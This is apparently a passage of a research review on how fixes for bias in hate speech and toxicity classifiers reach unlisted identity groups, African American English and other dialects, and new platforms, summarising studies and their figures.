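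In a pretrained transformer such as BERT, a fix to one word should carry over to more words. The model computes each word's representation from the whole sentence, using layers that all words share, and it was pretrained on related words in similar sentences. Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, found that correcting single words in BERT also affected words with related meanings.

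Pretraining can spread prejudice in the same way. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, removed every comment containing any of the 50 identity terms from the Wikipedia training data, then trained RoBERTa on the rest. The pattern of bias across terms was almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.93. In a network without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A pretrained classifier can therefore be biased against a group that its toxicity data never mention, and counting words in those data would not reveal this bias.

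### Leaving "woman" off the list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, ran a held-out test on a transformer. They trained BERT to detect misogyny in 4,000 English tweets, using Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on the importance of group names. One version penalised all 24 words on the list, and another left out "woman" and "women". The template test sentences contained 12 words for women.

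| Training | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.710 | 0.666 | 70.2 |
| Penalty, full list | 0.781 | 0.766 | 60.5 |
| Penalty, without "woman" and "women" | 0.686 | 0.674 | 43.7 |

Without those two words, the penalty gave almost no protection against bias and made the classifier much worse at detecting misogyny.

With the full list, the average subgroup AUC rose by 0.071, although only two of the 12 test words were on the list. If those two had produced the whole increase, each would have had to gain about 0.43. The improvement therefore probably spread from "woman" to other words for women, while penalties on words such as "Muslim" did not help. But results with the penalty varied greatly between training runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

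*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) presents GetFair, a system designed to handle groups it was not trained on. GetFair uses filters to remove information about a group from BERT's representation of a post. A second network generates each filter from a standard word vector for the group's name, so it can make one for "Muslim" without having trained on posts about Muslims. The filters learn what to remove through adversarial training, and an added penalty encourages similar filters for groups with similar word vectors.

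In one test on Jigsaw's data, the team held out comments about Muslims and white people. The two groups' false positive rates differed from the overall rate by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and their false negative rates by 0.9 points. Without the penalty that keeps similar groups' filters alike, a combined measure of these differences was ten times as large. Similarity between group names therefore seems to help a fix reach groups that were not on the list.

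The fairness scores are less impressive than they seem. Every test comment mentioned at least one held-out group, so equally high error rates for both groups would still give a perfect score. The experiment also did not include a BERT model without the fix for comparison. With women and black people held out instead, the groups' false negative rates differed from the overall rate by an average of 5.7 points, which implies a gap of about 11 points between the two groups. GetFair also requires information about which group a post is about, which human annotators supplied in these tests.

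### Spreading attention instead of listing words

Attanasio and colleagues' own method, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), does not need a list of identity terms. Each layer of BERT uses attention weights to rebuild the representation of every token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens in the text. If most of a token's attention weight is on itself, the rest of the text has little influence on its new representation.

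EAR measures how widely each token spreads its attention. It averages the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a′ᵢⱼ, the weight that token i gives to token j, and then calculates

aᵢⱼ = exp(a′ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a′ᵢₖ)

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ.

The entropy Hᵢ is highest when the token attends equally to every token. In a text of four tokens, the maximum is log 4, or about 1.39. A token that gives 97% of its attention to itself and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of about 1.28. Training minimises

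L = L′ − α Σ H^ℓ,

where L′ is the ordinary loss, H^ℓ is the average entropy in layer ℓ, and α sets how strongly training rewards wide attention.

On the misogyny templates, EAR raised subgroup AUC from 0.710 to 0.801 and BPSN AUC from 0.666 to 0.752. Its F1 on real tweets was 70.8, compared with 70.2 for plain BERT. EAR reduced bias about as much as the full list did, without the loss of accuracy.

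A second experiment used tweets about many groups for training and Dixon and colleagues' templates for testing. EAR raised subgroup AUC from 0.694 to 0.743, so it ranked the sentences better. But the published F1 scores imply that, at the default threshold, it flagged more than nine-tenths of the harmless sentences, compared with about a quarter for plain BERT. This may be partly because 88% of the training tweets were hateful.

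### Finding the words automatically

Developers can also draw up the list from the classifier's behaviour. An early attempt, *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020), looks for words that push predictions strongly towards one label. Its example is a classifier that has learned to associate "Pakistan" with hate. The paper warns against removing openly hateful words, which also push predictions towards "hateful".

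Cai and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by looking for words linked to false alarms. For each word w, they calculate

FPP(w) = harmless texts containing w that the classifier flags / all texts containing w.

If a word appears in 200 posts and the classifier wrongly flags 60 of them, its FPP is 0.30. A high value does not prove that the word caused the errors. If "mosque" appeared only in posts with "Muslim", and "Muslim" in no others, both words would have the same FPP even if only "Muslim" affected the score. The method therefore uses FPP to pick out about 0.2% of the vocabulary, then measures each candidate's importance with sampling and occlusion. It penalises the important ones during the next stage of training:

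L = L′ + λ Σ |ŷ − y| φ(w)².

Here φ(w) is the word's importance, ŷ is the classifier's score and y is the correct label, so the penalty is largest where the classifier is most wrong.

Cai and colleagues found that Kennedy and colleagues' manual list left out some neutral group names that strongly raised BERT's hate scores and included names that had less effect. The automatic list covered much of the manual one and could change as the classifier changed.

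This kind of search can only find words that cause errors in the training data. It would miss a name that never appears there, even if pretraining had linked it to abuse. Low attention entropy can also point to suspicious words, but Attanasio and colleagues warn that the resulting lists may be incomplete or include harmless words. Their list for misogyny contains "girls", "stupid" and "trying", so someone still has to decide which words should affect the score.

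### Repairing a model once and reusing it

Developers could also debias a pretrained model once, then let others adapt it to their own tasks. Jin and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa. They trained it on one hate speech dataset with a penalty on the importance of 25 group names, replaced its final classification layer, and then trained it without the penalty on a second dataset. The table shows the false positive equality difference on template sentences, where lower is better. "Gab to Gab" means the two datasets were halves of the same collection.

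| Training | Gab to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only, no penalty | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, penalty on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Training on an extra dataset reduced the bias even without a penalty, so the fairest comparison is between the second and third rows. The earlier penalty reduced the remaining difference by 43% when both datasets came from the same source, but by only 13% and 17% when they came from different forums. The Stormfront-to-Gab improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. Results were better on newspaper articles, where the share correctly left unflagged rose from 67% to 75% in one direction and from 77% to 81% in the other.

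Jin and colleagues suggest that part of the repair survives because the penalty reduces both the importance of the group names and the gradient of that importance, which indicates how readily further training will change it. Training is therefore less likely to restore the names' influence early in the second round. Freezing most of the network should have preserved the repair even better, but it made the classifier less accurate and increased bias in one of the two transfers between forums.

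The penalty covered the same 25 names throughout, so the experiment mainly tests whether a repair lasts and gives little evidence about whether it extends to new names.

Steed and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixes made before a model learns its final task. In one experiment, they removed gender associations from RoBERTa's representations, then trained it to identify people's occupations from biographies. The trained model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he" as when it used "she".

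For toxicity, they compared the influence of pretraining with that of the later training data. To measure the influence of pretraining, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about each group and scored how negative the completions were. A one-standard-deviation increase in negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic comments among those mentioning a group was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate.

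These findings are compatible with Jin and colleagues' results, because their first stage also trained the model to detect hate speech. Both studies suggest that a developer who starts from a debiased model still needs to check the new training data and test the finished classifier.

### Recognising abuse of an unfamiliar group

A classifier can also fail an unlisted group by missing abuse against it. Yoder and colleagues measured this by training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on hate speech against one group and testing it on hate speech against others. They used ten groups and kept the share of hateful posts at 30%. F1 was often above 70 for the group used in training but below 40 for a different group.

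Classifiers transferred best between groups of the same kind, such as two religions or two ethnic groups. Those trained on attacks based on race or religion did especially badly on attacks based on gender or sexuality. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because people often treat Muslims and Arabs as the same group. Most real classifiers train on attacks against many groups, so they should do better than these did, but they could still protect a new group poorly if people attack it in unfamiliar ways.

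In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tried to teach classifiers to recognise abuse independently of its target. They started with PLEAD, a collection of human-written posts in which annotators had marked the phrases that named a target, made a threat or compared people to animals. They then used language models to write about 364,000 posts in which every kind of target appeared equally often with every kind of hostile phrase. For example, "are terrorists" was no more common with Muslims than with any other group. They kept implausible combinations because dropping them would have restored the link between groups and stereotypes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' filter would often have removed these combinations.

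The team trained Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, to find threats. After training on the human-written posts, its F1 was 73.8 on similar posts but only 56.6 on the balanced ones. After training on a similar number of balanced posts, it scored 76.1 on balanced posts and nearly as well, 73.0, on human-written ones. The model trained on human-written posts had apparently learned to recognise threats partly by their usual targets.

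Calabrese and colleagues also built a benchmark that includes targets absent from the training data, such as pregnant women, veterans, Mongolians and Puerto Ricans. Replacing part of the human-written training data with balanced posts improved results on the benchmark without reducing performance on real posts. This is better evidence than a small swap gap that the models learned a general idea of abuse, because they had to recognise hostility towards new targets. But when an expert checked 800 of the benchmark's posts, only 76% had the right label, so even a perfect classifier would appear to make many mistakes.

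### Who gets left off

A classifier may protect people who belong to several groups less well than its results for each group suggest. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) found that a leading detector was much less accurate on attacks against gay men and black women. It attributes such differences largely to a shortage of training examples. A list of identity terms that includes "black" and "woman" covers both words in "black woman", but it does not supply examples of the abuse black women receive.

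The choice of groups also depends on the society. Dixon and colleagues' list includes "deaf" and "blind" but no caste names, so it would not lead a developer to test sentences about Dalits, the people at the bottom of South Asia's caste hierarchy. Bauer and colleagues had to adapt an English list for their Dutch classifier. They added Moroccans, a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out Sikhs because they considered the group irrelevant to hate speech there.

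Translation causes grammatical problems too. Dutch uses "Nederlands" for the adjective "Dutch" and "Nederlander" for a Dutch person, so Bauer and colleagues listed both. To keep the list manageable, they included "Marokkaans" ("Moroccan") but left out the inflected form "Marokkaanse" and plural nouns. Yet their own example of hate speech begins "All Moroccans", which requires a plural noun in Dutch.

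## Do the fixes reach dialects?

The fixes mostly do not reach dialects. In the most complete comparison, debiasing methods reduced false positives on tweets in African American English (AAE) by less than a fifth, and none clearly narrowed the gap between Black and white authors. Correcting suspect labels worked better, but the evidence is limited.

### A cue that names nobody

AAE is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Many African Americans do not use it, or use it only in some settings, and some people who are not African American do.

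*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares Perspective's toxicity scores for phrases in African American English (AAE) and their non-AAE equivalents. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, scored 95%. Neither sentence names a group, so a list of identity terms would not cover them.

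A developer could add "ass" to the list, but AAE also differs from other English in spelling ("dat"), in leaving out forms of "to be", and in using several negatives together. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six open language models continue AAE text in AAE, and found that grammar triggered bias most strongly, especially multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody". A developer can't swap or mask a missing verb, so making a counterfactual copy of an AAE tweet requires translating the whole tweet.

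Labelling errors are a further difficulty. Raters seem to have labelled most comments about gay people correctly, so the fixes for group names could rely on the labels. But suppose raters read 100 harmless AAE tweets and wrongly mark 40 as toxic. A classifier that flags those 40 and 6 of the other 60 has a measured false positive rate of 10%, because the test counts those 40 flags as correct. Its real rate is 46%. A fix that doesn't correct the labels will still train the classifier to flag the 40.

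### How raters judge AAE

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. One has about 25,000 tweets, found by searching for terms from a hate speech dictionary. The other, by Antigoni Founta and colleagues, has about 100,000. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a detector that had used about 60 million geotagged tweets and census data to learn which words are typical of Black and white neighbourhoods.

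The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely raters were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.36 in the second). A classifier trained on the first collection also wrongly flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that raters had considered inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English, the detector's category for language typical of white neighbourhoods. For the second collection, the figures were 26% and 4.5%.

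To find out whether raters were misjudging the dialect, Sap and colleagues had new raters assess 1,351 of the tweets. A control group of 110 people saw only the text. A second group of 143 also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third group of 81 saw the author's likely race. Each group gave each tweet five ratings. The table shows how often raters answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What raters saw | Could offend someone | Offensive to me |
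|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly lowered ratings of personal offence.

The experiment shows that raters' judgments depend on what they know about the writer. It is weaker evidence of how many of the original labels were wrong, because raters in the second and third groups learned from their instructions that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some may simply have followed that hint. Sap and colleagues also note that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

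Prejudice seems to explain part of the pattern. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap's team in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

The problem extends beyond two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five collections and ran them on tweets by users whose language was typical of Black or white neighbourhoods. All five classifiers applied at least one abuse label more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The one trained on Founta's collection labelled 28.9% of the Black-aligned tweets hateful or abusive, compared with 14.1% of the white-aligned ones.

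Davidson and colleagues looked separately at two words that are more common in the Black-aligned tweets: "b*tch" and the form of the n-word ending in "-a". The Founta-trained classifier flagged almost every tweet containing either word, whoever had written it. But the words appeared in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.7% of white-aligned ones, so they can explain only about 3 points of the 15-percentage-point gap between the groups. The rest must come from other words or from real differences in what people wrote.

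### Debiasing against dialect

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran the main test of whether general debiasing methods help. They took 86,000 tweets from Founta's collection, 32,000 of them toxic, trained RoBERTa-large, and tested it on 12,893 held-out tweets.

One method trains two models together. A simple "bias-only" model sees nothing except the detector's dialect estimates, while RoBERTa sees the full text. Training adjusts their combined prediction,

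p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

where p and b are the probabilities that RoBERTa and the bias-only model give to each label. The factor g(x), which the network learns, sets how much the bias-only model counts for tweet x. An extra penalty discourages the network from ignoring that model. After training, the developers discard the bias-only model and use RoBERTa alone.

Suppose g is 1 and the bias-only model gives every AAE tweet an 80% chance of being toxic. A toxic AAE tweet then gets a combined score of 0.9 if RoBERTa scores it 0.69, but a harmless one gets a combined score of 0.1 only if RoBERTa scores it about 0.03. Treating dialect as a sign of toxicity therefore reduces RoBERTa's training loss only a little, while finding evidence that an AAE tweet is harmless reduces it a lot.

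The other methods discard training tweets that look too easy, on the theory that a model can classify them with shortcuts. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on different parts of the data and removes the tweets that most of the classifiers label correctly. DataMaps records RoBERTa's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training, then sorts the tweets into easy (confidence stays high), hard (it stays low) and ambiguous (it fluctuates). Zhou and colleagues trained a new model on each selection, always keeping a third of the tweets and the original share of toxic ones.

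They measured false positives on AAE tweets in the test set and reported averages and standard deviations over three runs. They also ran the models on 12,000 unlabelled tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. For those tweets, the table gives the share flagged and the gap in percentage points.

| Training data or method | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap |
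|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no fix | 16.8% ± 0.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Debiasing against dialect | 16.1% ± 0.4 | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% ± 0.6 | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% ± 0.8 | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0% ± 0.4 | 12.2% | 6.8% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7% ± 0.2 | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.5% ± 2.8 | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 |
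| Corrected labels | 12.7% ± 0.0 | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Debiasing against dialect, which targets the problem directly, lowered the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. Training on the hard tweets lowered it by three points, far more than the variation between runs, and slightly improved overall accuracy. But it reduced the flagging rate for Black and white authors by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained.

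Zhou and colleagues do not report a spread for the gaps, and the small differences between them mean little. Training on a random third of the data, with no debiasing, gave a smaller gap than the method aimed at dialect. Black people made up 374 of the 4,132 survey participants. If they wrote a similar share of the tweets, the sample contained about 1,100 tweets by Black authors, and the uncertainty in each gap would be about one point.

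### Swear words and identity terms

The same study tried the two-model method on vocabulary, with a bias-only model that counted swear words. This reduced false positives on tweets with swear words from 64.7% (± 0.8) to 43.7% (± 3.1). The test set had 3,236 such tweets, including toxic ones. But on the 602 tweets with neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", false positives rose from 10.2% (± 1.3) to 14.0% (± 1.5). That increase is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

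A likely reason is that training made swear words less useful to RoBERTa, which then relied more on other words common in toxic tweets, including group names. The method also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. When the bias-only model counted identity terms and slurs as well as swear words, the false positive rate on the neutral identity terms was 11.2%, close to the original rate.

Training on the hard tweets gave the opposite pattern. False positives on identity terms fell to 6.3%, while those on swear words fell only to 62.0%. No method was best for every kind of word.

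The results for slurs and reclaimed words suggest that the labels themselves closely track which words a tweet contains. The published scores imply that raters judged only about 14 of the 553 test tweets with such words to be harmless. With so few examples, a classifier has little chance to learn the harmless uses.

### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should get the same label. They used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to translate the tweets, with four example pairs in the prompt. If raters had marked an AAE tweet as toxic but a classifier labeled its translation harmless, the team changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%.

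The model trained on the new labels had the lowest false positive rate on AAE tweets and the smallest gap between authors. Its F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test set kept the original labels, so some of the extra predictions counted as errors may have been correct.

The improvement for Black authors is smaller than it looks. If there were 1,100 tweets, the corrected labels kept about 22 of them from being flagged as toxic. Translating a tweet out of AAE can also remove an insult, and the new label then teaches the model to ignore abuse. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the 954 changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much abuse in AAE the new model missed. They present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little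 AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers as raters instead.

### Hiding the dialect, or reweighting its phrases

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied to dialect the adversarial training that earlier researchers had used on group identity. While the adversary learns to recognise AAE, the rest of the network learns to minimise

α J(toxicity prediction, y) + (1 − α) J(dialect prediction, 0.5).

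The second term is lowest when the adversary predicts the dialect no better than chance. The researchers set α to 0.05, which gave hiding the dialect much more weight than predicting toxicity.

On Founta's collection, the share of harmless AAE tweets classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one point. On the collection that began with a hate speech dictionary, that share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The researchers doubt that this second result is representative, because raters had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. A network can also learn little about harmless AAE from data with so few examples of it.

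Training never fully removed the dialect from the network's internal representation. The adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by at most about 10 points, and toxicity detection got much worse when the researchers continued training.

Reweighting needs no dialect labels. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, looked for two-word phrases that occurred mostly under one label, and gave more weight to training tweets in which the same phrases had a different label. This is instance weighting applied to phrases instead of group names. One tweet contains many phrases, so an algorithm chooses weights 1 + αᵢ for all the tweets together by minimising

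Σⱼ max over c of bⱼ꜀ + λ‖α‖,

where bⱼ꜀ is the weighted share of tweets containing phrase j that have label c. The last term keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

They trained BERT with these weights and tested it on 10,000 tweets from each of Davidson and colleagues' two groups. With the dictionary-based training data, the share of tweets classified as "offensive" fell from 36.0% to 19.3% for AAE tweets and from 14.3% to 10.6% for white-aligned tweets. That is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but F1 on ordinary test tweets fell from 91 to 86.

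With a second training collection, the results for "sexism" were worse than the summary suggests. Mozafari and colleagues report that the ratio of the AAE rate to the white-aligned English rate fell from 2.9 to 2.6. But both rates rose, from 16.2% to 23.5% for AAE and from 5.5% to 9.2% for white-aligned English, so the gap grew from 11 percentage points to 14. The researchers conclude that substantial bias remains.

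### Can these experiments measure dialect bias?

Most of these results depend on software that infers dialect from a few words. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls this "tricky and contended" and prefers labels from people. Davidson and colleagues say the dialect software may identify AAE partly by the same words that raters treat as abusive, which would inflate the measured bias.

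The bias is smaller but still present when tweets are grouped by their authors' self-reported race, which avoids relying on the dialect detector. In Sap and colleagues' tests, a classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive when its author was Black, compared with about twice as likely when the tweet was in AAE. A tweet's AAE score correlated only weakly (0.21) with its author being African American. Many tweets by Black authors contain little AAE, which may be why the best filter helped AAE tweets without narrowing the racial gap between authors.

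Comparing authors also requires assuming that the groups write equally toxic tweets on average, an assumption both Sap's and Zhou's teams state. Nobody has checked it, and it could be wrong in either direction. Davidson and colleagues expected more racist abuse in the white-aligned tweets, because Black people are often its targets. The assumption matters less for judging a fix, because the tweets are the same before and after. If the gap shrinks, the classifier has changed, even if we don't know how large the gap should be.

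Matched pairs, which express the same content in two dialects, avoid both problems. They have become the usual test for language models.

### Language models and newer filters

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 confrontational or frustrated messages in both standard American English and AAE, then asked 19 language models whether each was toxic. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have since been replaced by newer versions. Eighteen of the 19 called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. That average is imprecise because it is based on only 20 pairs. Because the messages were all angry, the test does not measure how often the models flag friendly AAE.

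The study also compared dialect with names. When a short biography had a typically Black name instead of a white one, all 19 models were more likely to call the person hireable, by 3 points on average. When a biography was in AAE, they were 30 points less likely to do so. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily see and left the less visible one in place. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a similar contrast in earlier models, which made comparatively positive statements about African Americans when race was explicit but judged them negatively when only dialect implied their race.

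Other tests found similar bias. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that Unitary's open toxicity model, toxic-bert, gave AAE texts 1.8 times the average toxicity score of standard English ones. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), nine of ten language models associated AAE speakers with more negative adjectives when describing them as neighbours, and all ten did when describing them as roommates. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) also found bias in reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. These models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on AAE texts and frequently gave them lower scores.

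Dialect can also help abuse get past filters. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators, including NSFW-T, an open filter built on DistilBERT, and OpenAI's commercial Moderation API. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts into five dialects.

| English variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
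|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's filter flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, so its problem was failing to flag harmful ones. Kim and colleagues also tested whether NSFW-T was reacting to unfamiliar text in general. They added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language model. The typos hardly changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged.

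They also retrained the network behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, false positive rates on the dialects differed from the rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points, with large variation between runs. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the difference, and even 1% dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points.

This is much better than any result researchers have achieved on tweets, probably because each translated prompt kept the label of its original, so no rater could misjudge the dialect. The task was also easy. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, and the balanced model classified nearly all of them correctly. The test used the same five dialects as the training data, so it does not show whether the fix would work on other dialects.

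The problem extends beyond English. OpenAI's filter caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a benchmark covering six varieties of Arabic, found that giving classifiers information about the dialect helped mainly encoder models, such as BERT. Large gaps between dialects remained, particularly for Maghrebi Arabic.

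## Do the fixes hold on new platforms and topics?

A fix for group names keeps much of its effect on a new platform, but the classifier may still flag far more harmless posts there than on the platform it was trained on. In the main experiment, hiding the names during training roughly halved false positives on both training platforms and new ones, but it did not make the classifier better at recognising hate speech on new platforms. It also could not help with misleading topic words or with datasets that define abuse differently.

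### What changes between platforms

The share of posts that are abusive varies widely, and this affects how often a classifier's flags are correct. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. In the six datasets they compared, the share ranged from 9.6% to 58.1%, because the collectors had looked for abuse. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a third of all posts are abusive, 89% of the posts it flags are abusive. If only 1% of all posts are abusive, just 14% of the posts the same classifier flags are abusive.

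People also discuss different groups on different sites. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, ranked the words most closely linked to hate speech on four platforms. The top words mostly concerned race on Stormfront and religion on Gab. The top ten on Twitter included "RT", which marks a reposted tweet and is a useful clue only on that site, and "Trump", which is probably useful for only a few years.

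Comment length and dialect also matter. Perspective's bias was worst in short comments, so a fix that looks adequate on long ones could work poorly on a site with short posts. According to *What Did You Learn To Hate?* by Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, raters' instructions also often differ, even between datasets on the same topic.

### How much worse do classifiers get?

Wiegand and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on each of their six datasets and tested it on the others. The table shows results for three of the datasets: Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, Founta's tweets, and tweets collected by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts. A classifier that flags nothing scores below 50.

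| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Founta | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Moving between Wikipedia and Founta's tweets lowered scores by only about three points, so a change of platform need not hurt performance much. The third collection transferred badly because of how Waseem and Hovy gathered it. Their searches returned many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "football" and "announcer" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

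A classifier could also score well on the collection by recognising three people's style and favourite subjects, because one author had written 99% of the racist tweets and two had written more than 70% of the sexist ones.

Park and colleagues used this collection for their gender swaps, but those swaps would leave "football" as strong a sign of abuse as before. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain the misleading words, the same remedy Dixon and colleagues used for "gay". They warn that this would be incomplete, because the collection contains many more such words than anyone has listed. When they deleted just 25 topic words, the classifier's score on its own dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

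BERT also does worse on unfamiliar data. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) trained it on each of four collections of tweets and tested each resulting classifier on all four. Classifiers trained on a different collection from the test set scored between 2 and 41 points lower than the one trained on the same collection. All the data came from Twitter, so a classifier can fail badly even on new data from the same platform.

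Researchers disagree about which training data transfers best. Swamy and colleagues concluded that data with a larger share of abuse transfers better. But Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, note that two of the datasets that transferred best in Wiegand and colleagues' tests had the smallest shares of abuse. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) ran the largest comparison, covering 1,698 classifiers and nine datasets, in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*. Their results did not confirm that the share of abuse matters. The classifier's score on its own dataset, the categories in the training and test data, and the proportion of unfamiliar words were better predictors of transfer.

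Newer models trained on many datasets lose much less. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 datasets. They then trained nine more versions, each without one of the datasets used for testing. Five of the 17 test tasks involve only deciding whether a post is abusive in some sense, such as hateful, offensive or sexist. On those five, leaving out the dataset's own training examples lowered the score by 2.6 to 7.7 points, with an average of 5. The average loss across all 17 tasks, many of which require finer distinctions, was 14 points.

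These scores cover all posts together, so they do not show whether the remaining mistakes fall mainly on harmless posts about particular groups. Finding that out requires testing a fix for group names on several platforms.

### Hiding group names on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli did this with BERT and posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. They chose datasets with similar definitions of hate speech, so differences in definition should affect their results less than they affected the earlier comparisons.

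To find possible shortcuts, they measured how strongly each word or word piece was associated with hateful posts on each platform, using a measure closely related to Panda and colleagues' nPMI. They put the four platforms' scores on a common scale, averaged them, and kept the 200 highest-ranked items. Two annotators then decided which of these referred to an identity and which could be hateful in themselves. The team counted slurs and words such as "idiots" and "kill" as real evidence of hate and treated the rest as shortcuts: 40 identity terms, including "Muslim", "gay" and "women", and 82 other items, including "people", "country", "streets" and many word endings.

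Ramponi and Tonelli tried deleting the shortcuts from the training posts and, in a separate version, masking them with a placeholder. Unlike blindness, masking applied only to training, so the classifier still saw the real words in the test posts. They suggest that masking works better because deletion moves a name's association with hate onto the words around it. With masking, the classifier can attach that association to the placeholder, which never appears after training.

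The table shows the results of training on Twitter and masking the 40 identity terms. The false positive rates cover only posts that contain one of those terms, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Test platform | False positives, no fix | False positives, masked | Macro F1, no fix | Macro F1, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 11.0% | 5.4% | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Reddit | 29.9% | 12.6% | 60.6 | 57.7 |
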